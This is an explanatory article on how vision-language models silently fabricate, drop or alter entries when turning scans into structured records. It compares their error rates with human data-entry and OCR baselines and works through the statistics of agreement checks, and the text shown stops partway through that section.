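# Detecting fabricated and dropped entries in records made by vision-language models

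## What a silent error is and how it is counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Businesses, hospitals and archives use VLMs to turn photographs and scans into records such as inventories, forms, tables and transcripts. Other software then works from the record and rarely goes back to the image. Some of what the model writes is wrong, and nothing in the output reveals the error. Researchers study how these errors arise, how often they occur, and how to find them without redoing the work by hand.

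### From a delivery note to a stock figure

Warehouses already act on records that models make from images. IFS's *Scan Delivery Note*, a documentation page from a business software maker, describes the steps. A worker uploads a supplier's delivery note as a PDF or a picture. A large language model reads it and fills in a header naming the supplier and a table of part lines with descriptions, part numbers, quantities and order references. The worker reviews the table and presses Finish. The software then creates an "Incoming Dispatch Advice", its notice of a delivery, and, if the worker has chosen that option, a receipt for the goods at a given location. Stock counts, reorders and payments can all depend on that table.

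So a person does check the result, but the instructions are to verify the supplier and complete whatever was "missing in the scanned document or could not be recognized", which directs the worker's attention to gaps. An invented line leaves no gap, and neither does a skipped one, because the table just has one row fewer.

The *source* is the page, object or scene that a record should describe. An *entry* is one row or item in the record, and a *field* is one value within it, such as a date or a quantity. A *fabricated entry* has nothing in the source to support it. The term also covers a single made-up value, such as a batch number in a box that the supplier left empty. A *dropped entry* is something in the source that should be in the record but is missing. An *altered entry* corresponds to something in the source but gives a wrong value, such as 70 hose clamps where the source lists 10.

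Any of these is a *silent error* if it passes every check that the receiving system applies, so whether an error is silent depends partly on the system. Software that compares deliveries with purchase orders would catch a record of 70 clamps against an order for 10. But if the supplier sent only 8 and the model wrote 10, the record would match the order and the software would miss the error.

### Why a valid format proves so little

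The software that receives the record needs a predictable structure, usually JSON, a text format of named values. One line of the delivery note might become `{"part_no": "4471-B", "description": "hose clamp 25 mm", "quantity": 10}`. The developer writes a *schema*, which lists the fields and the type of each. It can also set limits on numbers and patterns for strings. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* says the output will always follow the schema. But if the schema limits quantities to between 1 and 999, both 10 and 70 are valid, so it would not catch a 10 misread as 70. The guide warns that the output "can still contain mistakes", and that input unrelated to the schema can lead to hallucinations because the model will try to fill the schema anyway.

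One of the rules even encourages fabrication. Every field must be marked as required, so the model returns a value for each. A developer who expects some boxes to be empty has to allow `null`, the JSON for "no value", separately for each of those fields. If `null` isn't allowed, the model's only valid way to report that a quantity is too smudged to read is a placeholder such as 0.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often output from 21 models was valid with how often it was correct. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, returned valid output 99.3% of the time, but got only 79.8% of individual values and 46.9% of whole answers exactly right. In one example, a model wrote "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", and the output passed every format check. All models received text, even for records that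 began as images, so errors by the models in reading images explain none of the gap. Exact matching is also strict, giving no credit for "United States" in place of "American".

Malformed output is easy to catch because the parser fails on it. *VAREX* (2026), a document extraction benchmark, found that as models grow from 2 to 4 billion parameters, their errors shift from format failures to misread characters, hallucinated values and missed fields. Past that size, a parser accepts most of the remaining errors.

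### Two ways of reading a page

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of text-reading systems, break a VLM into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A projector converts these into a form that a language model can take as input. The language model then writes the record one *token* at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is a product of such steps:

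$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid \text{image, prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\ \text{image, prompt})$$

Each token depends on the image, the instructions and everything the model has already written. Suppose the model has reached the quantity of hose clamps, and a smudge covers the first digit. The pixels fit 10, 40 and 70 about equally well, but the rows above read 10, 20 and 10, and clamps often come in tens. The model therefore gives 10 the highest probability and writes it, and the output looks the same as if the digit had been clear.

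The *language prior* is a model's expectation of what text is likely, which can override what the image shows. It also largely explains why VLMs read so well. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) links these priors to both strong reading and silent rewriting of imperfect text.

Dropped entries come out of the same process. A list ends when the model writes the closing bracket, and nothing forces it to cover every line first. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, found that commercial VLMs often cut long lists short. The score of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than fifty. (The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, a vendor whose own product ranks first on it, though that gives no obvious reason to doubt the drop within one model.)

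*Traditional optical character recognition (OCR)* identifies characters from their shapes, with little or no model of which words are likely to appear. A typical engine finds the lines of text, scores each thin slice of a line against a set of characters, and converts the scores into a string. It has no component that generates new text from its earlier output.

In practice, the difference matters most when characters are unclear. Traditional OCR tends to turn a smudged "clamp" into something like "c1arnp", which a reader or a spelling check will notice. A VLM tends to produce either the correct word or a wrong one that looks fine, such as "cable".

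Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, saw this on microfilmed papers from the Uruguayan dictatorship. They count an error as a hallucination if the text is plausible but unsupported or contradicted by the image. Reading an "e" as a "c" on a degraded page is still an ordinary misreading. Given a region with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs wrote plausible words, although the researchers had told the prompted models to mark unreadable text as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same region, which suggests that the words came from the models' priors. VLMs also added names to lists that were clearly legible. This part of the study is qualitative, so it shows that these errors happen but not how often.

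How strong is the contrast? Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran five VLMs and two traditional engines, Tesseract and Kraken, on Ancient Greek and Arabic books, and checked how often a misread word was a real word:

| Share of misreadings that are real words | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five VLMs, pooled | 27.2% | 44.5% |
| Tesseract | 21.2% | 34.3% |
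| Kraken | 17.1% | 21.9% |

The difference is one of degree, and most VLM misreadings in these scripts were still non-words. The two families differ even less in how often they omit words. In Greek, the study's error counts work out to about 11 omitted words per thousand for Kraken and 7 to 19 for the VLMs.

*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for eighteenth-century English print, comparing the VLM Qwen with TrOCR, a dedicated recognizer. Qwen made fewer errors overall, but it changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", while TrOCR's errors include the nonword "Celteze" for "Celtæ". The overall share of real-word errors did not clearly differ between the two. TrOCR also has a text-generating decoder, so the study compares weaker and stronger language priors and is a poor test of traditional OCR.

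In an inventory, any string of digits is a plausible number, so a misread quantity is equally hard to spot from either kind of reader. Visibly garbled text is therefore a far better sign of errors in the description column than in the quantities.

### The measures, and one inventory

The *field error rate* is the ratio that clinical data managers also use:

$$\text{field error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong field values}}{\text{field values inspected}}$$

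*Precision* and *recall* work on whole entries. Precision falls when the record contains fabricated entries, and recall falls when entries are missing:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{entries that match the source}}{\text{entries in the record}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{entries that match the source}}{\text{entries the source calls for}}$$

Benchmarks often combine them into $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

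For running text the standard measure is the *character error rate* (CER). It takes the smallest number of substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that turn the correct text into the output, and divides by the length $N$ of the correct text. Invented characters therefore count as insertions and missing ones as deletions:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The *word error rate* (WER) is the same ratio with words in place of characters.

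Now suppose the delivery note lists 21 products and the model returns a table of 20 rows. It has invented one row, dropped two, and written 70 instead of 10 in one of the 19 genuine rows. The table is only one row short, although three entries are fabricated or missing, and the counts would match if the model had invented one more row.

Precision is 19/20, or 95%, and recall is 19/21, or 90.5%, if the row with the wrong quantity counts as a match. If a match requires every value to be right, precision falls to 90% and recall to 85.7%.

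The field error rate depends heavily on what the inspector counts. Suppose the table has six columns. Part number, description and quantity are always filled in. Batch number, expiry date and remarks are blank on the paper, and the model correctly left them blank. The invented row then adds three wrong values, and each dropped row omits three.

| Rows inspected | Wrong or missing values | Rate, filled fields only | Rate, blank fields included |
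|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 genuine rows | 1 | 1/57 = 1.8% | 1/114 = 0.9% |
| All 20 rows in the record | 4 | 4/60 = 6.7% | 4/120 = 3.3% |
| The record plus the 2 dropped rows | 10 | 10/66 = 15.2% | 10/132 = 7.6% |

The same table can give an error rate anywhere from 0.9% to 15.2%, depending on how errors are counted. Counting blank fields halves the rate in every line, because half the fields are blank. But leaving them out would miss errors such as a made-up batch number in an empty box, which are exactly what a check should find. Zhang and colleagues give credit for a correctly empty field. That is defensible, but a mostly empty form will then score well almost regardless of errors in the filled fields.

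The rule for pairing rows matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues pair each row with its closest counterpart, regardless of order. Singh and colleagues pair rows by position because they consider order part of the task for things like receipts. Under their rule, if the model skips the third product, every later row is one place too high and most of the values in those rows count as wrong.

If each line of the note has 40 characters, the invented row adds 40 insertions, the dropped rows 80 deletions and the wrong quantity one substitution, so CER is 121/840, or 14.4%. (If the invented row stood next to a dropped one, the alignment could treat it as a replacement and need fewer edits.) The wrong quantity contributes 0.12 percentage points, and ten missing commas would contribute ten times as much. Gardella and colleagues object to CER and WER because swapping one person's name for another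 barely changes either number. Field error rate and recall also don't reflect the consequences of an error unless an auditor adds weights for severity.

CER is also undefined on a blank page, where $N$ is zero, so it cannot measure text that a model invents there. Li and colleagues report that a bug kept blank pages out of the training data of olmOCR 2, an open document reader, which then hallucinated on blank input. Fixing the bug left its benchmark scores unchanged. CER can also exceed 100%, because a model can insert any number of extra characters. In the Arabic test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, one VLM fell into repetition on 49 lines, and its CER on those lines averaged 6,894%. Such extreme values can distort the mean. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72% and a mean of 11.17%.

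### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on how common silent errors are and how to catch them. Audits of records made by people and scanners provide a baseline but don't measure VLMs directly. They cover *record abstraction*, in which someone reads a patient's chart or another free-form file and fills in a structured form, and *double keying*, in which two people enter the same source independently and a third settles the differences. Probability and sampling theory establish what a check can prove in principle, to the extent that the theory's assumptions hold. They apply to the *agreement check*, which accepts a value when two independent readings match and sends it to review when they differ. This check misses any *shared error*, in which both readers make the same mistake. The theory also applies to the direction of checking. A *record-to-source check* looks up entries in the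 source and finds fabricated and altered ones, while a *source-to-record check* looks up items from the source in the record and finds dropped ones. In controlled experiments, researchers alter a page or count objects in advance, so they know the right answers and can isolate a cause, but the error rates apply only to the material they built. Studies of real documents and working systems are closest to practice, but someone must first establish the right answers and makes some errors in doing so. Trials of detection methods measure how many errors a check catches and how many correct entries it flags, for the mix of errors in that trial.

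## Error rates measured when people and scanners make records

For decades, auditors have counted the mistakes people make when they turn paper into records, and those counts give a baseline for judging models. A model that gets 2% of values wrong would do worse than a typist who gets 0.3% wrong but better than a hospital researcher who gets 7% wrong. Both human figures are realistic, but they describe different jobs, so the baseline has to come from a job similar to the model's.

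### Ninety-three papers and four methods

Much of the evidence comes from clinical research, where wrong values can distort a trial's results. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) searched the medical database PubMed, and the references of the papers they found, for reports of data accuracy in trials and patient registries. Their review, *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, covers 93 papers published from 1978 to 2008. They stopped at 2008 because hospitals were moving to web-based data entry, and later papers often don't make clear whether anyone had copied the values onto a worksheet first.

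The field error rate in this work follows the guidelines of the Society for Clinical Data Management. One reader took the numbers of errors and fields from each paper and converted them to errors per 10,000 fields. Some papers covered several databases or several steps, such as chart to form and form to database, so the 93 papers gave 124 rates.

Garza and colleagues sorted these by method. Besides record abstraction and double entry (the clinical name for double keying), they looked at single entry, in which one person types a structured form into a database, and optical scanning. Scanning includes software that reads characters and simpler software that detects ticked boxes.

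| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% | 0.70–27.84% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% | 0.02–3.58% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% | 0.04–0.33% |

The rates run from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields. At the average rates, a single typist entering delivery notes with 21 products and three filled fields per product would get about one value wrong in every five or six notes. Double entry would leave about one wrong value in every eleven notes, and abstraction would produce about four errors per note.

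Pooling such rates takes some care. Meta-analysts usually give each study a weight of one over its variance, so that large studies count for more. But the variance of an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ fields is $p(1-p)/n$, which shrinks toward zero as $p$ does, and a study with hardly any errors would then swamp the rest. Garza and colleagues therefore applied the Freeman–Tukey transformation first. In its usual form, for $x$ errors in $n$ fields, it is

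$$t = \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x}{n+1}} + \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x+1}{n+1}}$$

The variance of $t$ is about $1/(n+\tfrac{1}{2})$ for almost any error rate. They then averaged the transformed values with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate differs from study to study. Each study gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance from sampling within the study and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates between studies. Finally they converted the average back to a percentage. Along the way they removed nine papers as statistical outliers, which left 84.

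For abstraction, $\tau^2$ is much larger than the sampling variance within studies. A companion paper, *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), reports an $I^2$, the share of the variation between studies that sampling chance cannot explain, of 99.8%. The studies therefore get nearly equal weights, so a small audit counts about as much as a huge one and 6.57% is close to a plain average.

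The confidence interval of roughly 5.5% to 7.7% is for the average abstraction error rate. A new project's rate could fall well outside it, since published rates start at 0.7% and the top quarter run from 9% to almost 28%.

Some of that spread comes from the way auditors count. Garza and colleagues cite earlier work showing that counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Auditors differ on whether to accept a date that is a few days off, whether to include empty fields, and whether to count a value again everywhere the software copied it. Garza and colleagues suspect that projects tend to choose rules that count more fields and fewer errors, and that projects with bad results publish less often. Both would make the pooled rates too low.

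The comparison between methods is weaker still. Only eight of the 93 papers included a comparator. The others report one error rate for one project, usually as a side note to a clinical result. A project that uses double entry may also have clearer forms and more careful staff, and the table cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of double entry.

Auditors have traditionally compared the database with the paper form, which shows typing errors but not mistakes made in filling in the form from the patient's chart. Others compare two datasets that should match, which gives a discrepancy rate, but without the source nobody can tell which of the two values is wrong.

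### Why abstraction is so much worse than copying

The pooled error rate for abstraction is more than 20 times the rate for single entry. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues describe abstraction as some plain matching of chart to form, plus the extra work of categorizing, coding, interpreting, summarizing and calculating.

Suppose a form has a field for the date of the first symptoms. The admission note reads "unwell since the weekend", a nurse wrote down Monday, and the referral letter gives a date a week earlier. The abstractor has to find all three, decide which one to use, and turn a phrase into a date, while a typist who gets the finished form only has to copy eight digits.

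In a case like this, the correct date depends on a rule, and if the rule is vague, two careful people will write different dates. An auditor then records an error even though nobody misread anything. So some of the 6.57% probably comes from disagreement about what belonged on the form.

Garza and colleagues also encountered this on a small scale, since pulling error counts out of 93 papers is itself abstraction. Their reader went back to 10% of the papers at least a year later. The reliability score was 97% for the number of fields, but only 85% for the number of errors.

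The companion paper describes an attempt to lower the error rate with better rules, in a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal at 30 US sites. The team trained its abstractors and wrote guidelines for where in the chart to find each value, and where to look next if it wasn't there. During the study, a second person re-abstracted more than 200 of the roughly 1,800 cases. When the team traced an error to an ambiguous guideline, it rewrote the guideline.

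The error rate was 1.04% of all fields, or 2.57% of the fields that held a value, so the choice of denominator alone changes the rate by a factor of about 2.5. Even the higher figure is well below 6.57%. Garza and colleagues credit the training and continuous checks, which is plausible, but the study had no group that worked without them, and the comparison was with papers from 1978 to 2008 that covered different diseases, charts and forms. The 2.57% rate is still about nine times the pooled rate for single entry, so clear rules seem to close a good part of the gap but far from all of it.

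Error rates are higher in a neighboring field, where researchers abstract numbers from journal articles to combine the results of medical trials. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites a study that found an error rate of about 30% for a single abstractor. That study used a strict standard, counting any small discrepancy from the reference answer as an error. Another study cited in the paper found abstraction errors in 20 of 42 published reviews. All of these errors changed the pooled result, but none changed the review's conclusion.

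### Typing twice or looking twice

In the pooled figures, double entry only halves the error rate of single entry, from 0.29% to 0.14%. Studies that tried several methods on the same forms found a much larger difference.

Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared single entry, double entry and scanning with forms-reading software. They randomly selected 200 patients from a Danish group of 5,777 people with hip replacements, each of whom had filled in two paper questionnaires about their health. They processed the forms by all three methods and compared the results field by field. Nearly all the answers were ticks in boxes, but one question asked for a handwritten number from 0 to 100.

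| Errors | Single entry | Double entry | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick boxes (21,608 fields) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Handwritten numbers (297 digit fields) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For tick boxes, double entry and the scanner each made one error, while single entry made eight. The handwriting counts are too small to rank the methods, but the scanner's error rate was about 200 times higher on handwritten digits (1%) than on ticks (0.005%). Garza and colleagues pooled both kinds of scanning, so their 0.74% error rate may not describe either kind well.

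When the scanning software could not interpret an answer, it stopped and waited for an operator to enter the right code. This happened for about 20% of the handwritten numbers and for between 0.25% and 2.2% of the tick-box answers, depending on the questionnaire. The scanner's error rates would have been higher without the operator.

Error rates also depend on the unit counted. Paulsen and colleagues count every box as a field, so a question with three possible answers counts as three fields. Their eight single-entry errors come to 0.04% of fields, 0.17% of questions or 2% of questionnaires. *Evaluation of a computer-assisted data entry procedure (including Teleform)* (2003) reports a British scanning trial in which 3% of questionnaires had an error, but only 0.041% of items did.

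Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method*, compared double entry with a visual check common in Japan, in which one operator reads the typed data aloud while another follows on the original form. They used 560 forms from a kidney transplant registry, with 104,720 fields in total. Single entry got 358 of these fields wrong, a rate of 0.34%, which is close to the pooled rate of Garza and colleagues.

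Double entry, with a different operator doing the second typing, caught 88.3% of the errors, while reading aloud with a different operator caught 59.5%. If the operators then fixed every error they caught, about 42 would remain after double entry and about 145 after reading aloud. Double entry took 74.8 hours of work, compared with 57.9 for reading aloud.

Catching 88% of errors leaves about an eighth of them, which fits Paulsen and colleagues' ratio of one error to eight. The halving in the pooled data therefore probably understates how much double entry reduces errors, most likely because the pooled figures compare different projects and many single-entry projects also used automatic checks as data were typed.

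Plain visual checking did even worse in an experiment with students. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets each using single entry, double entry or visual checking. The visual checkers ended up with about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry group, and did not do significantly better than the single-entry group, who checked nothing. 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of a questionnaire's consistency, sometimes off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

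The gap may be so much wider than in the Japanese registry because students with little training have less at stake than registry staff, but double entry did better than checking in both cases. A probable cause is that the second typist enters a value without seeing the first one, and software then compares the two. A checker sees the typed value first, and a slightly unclear "10" on paper looks fine to someone who has just read "10" on a screen.

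Garza and colleagues cite older studies from other fields, including industrial quality control and the reading of chest X-rays, that put the error rate of human inspectors between 16.4% and 30.0%. If those errors are all misses, a person who checks a record misses between about one in six and almost one in three of its mistakes. Operators who checked by reading aloud missed about 40% of mistakes even when fresh. A warehouse worker who reviews a scanned delivery note before pressing Finish is doing the same kind of visual check as the inspectors.

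The gain from doing everything twice looks smaller for abstraction. Saldanha and colleagues cite a study in which one abstractor plus a checker made about 20% more errors than two independent abstractors who settled their differences. Independent work took about 50% longer. The study is weak evidence because it had four abstractors and one topic. But a small gain would make sense if many abstraction errors come from unclear rules, because a second abstractor applies the same rules.

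### What two keyers both get wrong

Double keying catches slips such as mistyped characters, skipped lines and swapped digits. Two people rarely make the same slip in the same field, so comparing their entries exposes the error.

Double keying misses errors that both keyers make, which can come from the page or from the instructions. If a supplier writes a 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a 7, both keyers may type 70 hose clamps instead of 10. The software finds a match, so no one looks again. Or the instructions may say to enter the figure in the "Quantity" column, when that column holds the quantity ordered and the driver has written the quantity delivered in the margin. Both keyers then follow the instructions and enter the same wrong figure. The software also misses an omission if both keyers take a handwritten line at the foot of the page for a remark and leave it out.

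Most of these studies can't measure how common such shared errors are. Paulsen and colleagues took a value as correct when all three methods gave the same one, and checked the paper original only when they differed. If all three methods misread a tick in the same way, the misreading would count as correct for each of them.

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports double entry at four sites. At the worst site, the two entries differed for 2.12% of the variables, and these differences affected 44% of the subjects. After supervisors resolved the differences, the project reported an error rate of 0% at every site. This rate means that no known mismatches remained, which is true of any double-entry project that finishes its corrections.

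The two readings also have to be independent, and they are less independent when the same person does both. In the Japanese registry, the share of errors caught by second typing fell from 88.3% to 69.0% when the same operator typed the form again. Hinchcliff, Just and colleagues (2012), in *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, had a research assistant type 11 values from each of 100 lung-function reports and retype them a week later. A program extracted the same values from the reports' text. The assistant and the program disagreed on six of 1,100 values, and the assistant was wrong in all six.

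The error rate is low, at 0.5%, but two of the six errors were in patient record numbers. A wrong record number counts as one error even though it can attach ten correct measurements to the wrong person.

Resolving mismatches between two entries can also introduce errors. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. But whenever students in that group made a mistake, they had made the two entries match each other, sometimes by adding a new error. The software flagged values that differed, and making them equal cleared the warning. The researchers suggest having a new person make the corrections and telling that person to match the original sheet.

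Another way to reduce shared errors is to use two different kinds of reader. In *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health professionals typed the questionnaires, a technical team scanned them with mark-reading software, and disagreements were settled by checking the paper form. In an early comparison, the two versions differed in 2.67% of answers. Typists can lose their place and scanners can miss faint marks, so their errors should fall on different fields more often than those of two typists. Checking one model with another relies on the same hope that their errors will differ. Neither method detects a box that the patient ticked by mistake.

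### Accuracy targets for digitized text

Libraries faced the same problem on a larger scale. They had millions of newspaper pages to convert, usually with traditional OCR, and they hired contractors who quoted accuracy as a percentage.

For *How Good Can It Get?* (2009), Holley, who managed the newspaper program at the National Library of Australia, asked other libraries and contractors what OCR accuracy they considered acceptable. They broadly agreed that 98–99% was good, 90–98% average and anything below 90% poor, but not on whether these figures referred to characters or words, or to a page or an article. Many also confused accuracy with confidence, the score from 0 to 9 that OCR software gives each character based on how well it matches known shapes.

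Only a comparison with the page shows whether a character is right. That was too expensive for whole collections, so contractors often quoted the software's confidence instead. Even Holley's own test, in which 45 sample pages scored between 71% and 98%, measured character confidence. More recently, in *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues checked the confidence scores of several OCR engines against correct transcriptions and found that the scores can be a useful indicator of quality.

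Projects paid for double keying when text had to be nearly perfect. Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken, who worked on the Deutsches Textarchiv, a large corpus of historical German texts, write in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying* (2013) that the method is reputed to be the most accurate for mass digitization. Vendors generally advertise accuracy of 99.95% to 99.98%. WWP's *Encoding Guide for Early Printed Books*, from a project that encodes early texts by women, says the best results reach 99.995%, or one wrong character in 20 pages.

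Advertised accuracy rates are hard to verify. According to Haaf and colleagues, they generally come from small samples. An accuracy of 99.95% means one error in 2,000 characters, and 99.98% means one in 5,000. A sample of 5,000 characters would contain, on average, two or three errors at the lower accuracy and one at the higher, and chance could easily make the less accurate text look better. A buyer who checks a couple of pages can't tell which of these rates the vendor has delivered.

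*Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (Tanner, Muñoz and Ros, 2009) reports a study of the accuracy of the British Library's newspaper archive, which the library hired the three to carry out. They sampled about 1% of more than two million pages and picked two areas on each sampled page. A data-entry company double keyed 100 words from each area, to a specified accuracy of 99.98%, and software aligned the keyed words with the OCR text. Besides characters and words, they counted three things that readers search for: "significant" words (all words except common ones such as "the" and "he"), significant words with a capital letter, which are mostly names, and numbers.

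| Share read correctly | 19th-century newspapers | Burney Collection (17th and 18th centuries) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Words | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Significant words | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Capitalized significant words | 63.4% | 47.4% |
| Numbers | 64.1% | 59.3% |

In the 19th-century papers, about one character in six was wrong (84% accuracy), but more than one name in three (63% accuracy) and more than one number in three were wrong. The accuracy for names matters far more to a family historian searching for a surname than the accuracy for characters.

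Part of the gap arises because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong, and longer words have more characters to get wrong. If errors fell on characters at random, a five-letter word would be entirely right with a probability of $0.836^5$, or 41%. The measured figure for all words was 78%, so errors must cluster. For example, a smudge or a fold ruins some words completely and leaves the rest of the line intact.

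Word accuracy can't be calculated from character accuracy alone, because it also depends on how the errors are spread across words. Tanner and colleagues give the example of a page with 1,000 five-letter words and 90% of its characters right. The 500 wrong characters could fill 100 words, leaving 900 correct, or each fall in a different word, leaving 500 correct.

The remaining gap comes from the built-in word lists that OCR engines use. An engine compares each word with its list and may raise its confidence in the characters if it finds a match. This helps with common words such as "the" and "government", but it does little for an unusual surname and nothing for a price or a date, because any digit may follow any other. Tanner and colleagues point to word length and missing dictionary entries as likely reasons for the poor results on names. The software therefore reads common words more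 accurately than the names, prices and dates that matter more, and an average over all characters hides this difference.

Holley reports that about 30,000 articles in the Australian archive contained the word "Sydnoy". Five of the six letters are right, which is 83% character accuracy, but a search for "Sydney" won't find it. OCR errors like this one repeat because the engine keeps confusing the same two shapes. A second run would therefore produce "Sydnoy" again, and an agreement check would accept it.

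Tanner and colleagues meant their figures as an upper limit. They chose some of the clearest areas on the page and avoided tables and lists wherever they could. This is reasonable for newspapers, but tables and lists are the parts most like an inventory, and the audit provides very little information about them.

The Australian library knew it could not make the whole text uniformly accurate, so it paid a contractor to correct only the headings and first four lines of each article, to 99.5% accuracy, so that readers could at least judge the search results. The rest stayed as the software had read it until the library let the public make corrections online. In about three months, volunteers corrected 700,000 lines in 50,000 articles. They could change existing lines but not add new ones, so they could not restore lines that the software had skipped.

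### Missing values, and the comparison with models

The field error rate has a similar blind spot when auditors start from the record, because dropped entries aren't in it.

The studies that do count omissions find many of them. Ley, Rijal and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of erroneous data entries in paper based and electronic data collection*, had staff at a hospital in Nepal record the same 358 patients twice, once on paper forms that they later typed up and once directly on tablets. Of 18,616 pairs of entries, 12.6% differed. In 64% of those differences, one record had a value and the other was blank. Missing values were twice as common in the records that began on paper.

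Close to half of these omissions, however, seem to be cases where one record held a code for "not available", "not relevant" or a negative result and the other was blank. A missing negative result is lost information, but a missing "not relevant" is harmless. Because there was no reference to compare with, 12.6% is a rate of disagreement, and nobody knows how the errors divide between the two records. A value missing from both is not counted as a difference.

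The wrong values in this study were also nearly all plausible. Both systems checked whether numbers fell within a set range, and only two of the 2,352 differences involved a value outside it. Where the two malaria parasite counts for a patient differed, the typical gap was 55% of the larger count. People who type into a constrained form also produce errors that are hard to notice. Ley and colleagues conclude that the range checks did harm, because an absurd number would have made the mistake obvious.

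Laboratory values differed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 5.8% for values recorded with the patient present. The laboratory errors came in unbroken sequences, and the researchers suspect that someone had assigned the wrong patient codes. If so, much of the laboratory data was correct but filed under the wrong person, as happened when the research assistant mistyped two record numbers.

A model's error rate should be compared with the rate for people doing the same task. Copying a clearly printed delivery note is data entry, for which the human error rate is 0.29% with one typist and 0.14% with two. Filling in a form from 40 pages of hospital notes is abstraction, for which 6.57% is the better guide, or 1% to 2.6% for a trained team with good guidelines. Comparing a model's copying errors with the 6.57% rate for abstraction makes the model look more than 20 times better than it should. The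 rates are also comparable only if the model's errors are counted by the same rules as the human ones, and most of the human rates come from paper-based work before 2008.

The experiments on checking should apply to model-made records better than the error rates do, at least where a person does the checking. Rereading a record is a weak check for a person, whoever wrote it, and an independent second reading of the source is a stronger one. How much stronger depends on how often the two readers make the same error. Results from two human typists don't show how often two models trained on much the same text would do so.

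There is hardly any human baseline for fabricated and dropped entries. The pooled rates count invented values together with mistyped digits, so they can't show how often people invent values. The closest figure here for dropped entries is the one from Nepal, which comes from forms with a fixed set of questions, where each missing answer left an empty box.

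## What agreement between two readings can prove

Running two models on the same page uses the same idea as double keying. How much a match proves depends on how often the models make the same mistake, which the two readings alone can't show.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that two readers have field error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one reader makes a mistake by the other on the same field no more likely. Both readers then get a share $e_1e_2$ of the fields wrong. An agreement check still catches the problem if they wrote different wrong values. If $s$ is the chance that two wrong readings of the same field coincide, the share of all fields in which the check accepts an error is

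$$P(\text{accepted error}) = e_1 e_2 s$$

The check sends the other fields to review, so the useful figure is the share of errors among accepted fields. The readers agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake, which gives

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{e_1 e_2 s}{(1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1 e_2 s}$$

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, applies the independence argument to two models that transcribed a French medical directory with word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%. Yi uses these as field error rates, which could be higher because a field is wrong if any of its words is wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.38%, and Yi concludes that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields should contain an error. But 0.38% is a share of all fields, and the models would agree on only about 88% of them. Even if the models always gave the same wrong reading when both were wrong,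 the error rate among accepted fields would be 0.44%, or 1 in 229, which is a tenth of the better model's rate.

The value of $s$ depends on the field. A tick box has only one wrong answer, so two wrong readings must match and $s$ is 1. A smudged digit leaves a few candidates. Text invented for an unreadable line could be almost anything, and on the Uruguayan microfilm different models wrote different words. But a short list of options raises $s$. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. It is safer to assume $s$ is 1 unless someone has measured it.

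### When the same fields are hard for both readers

Independence matters much more than $s$. Give each reader an error indicator, which is 1 when the reader gets a field wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two indicators. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

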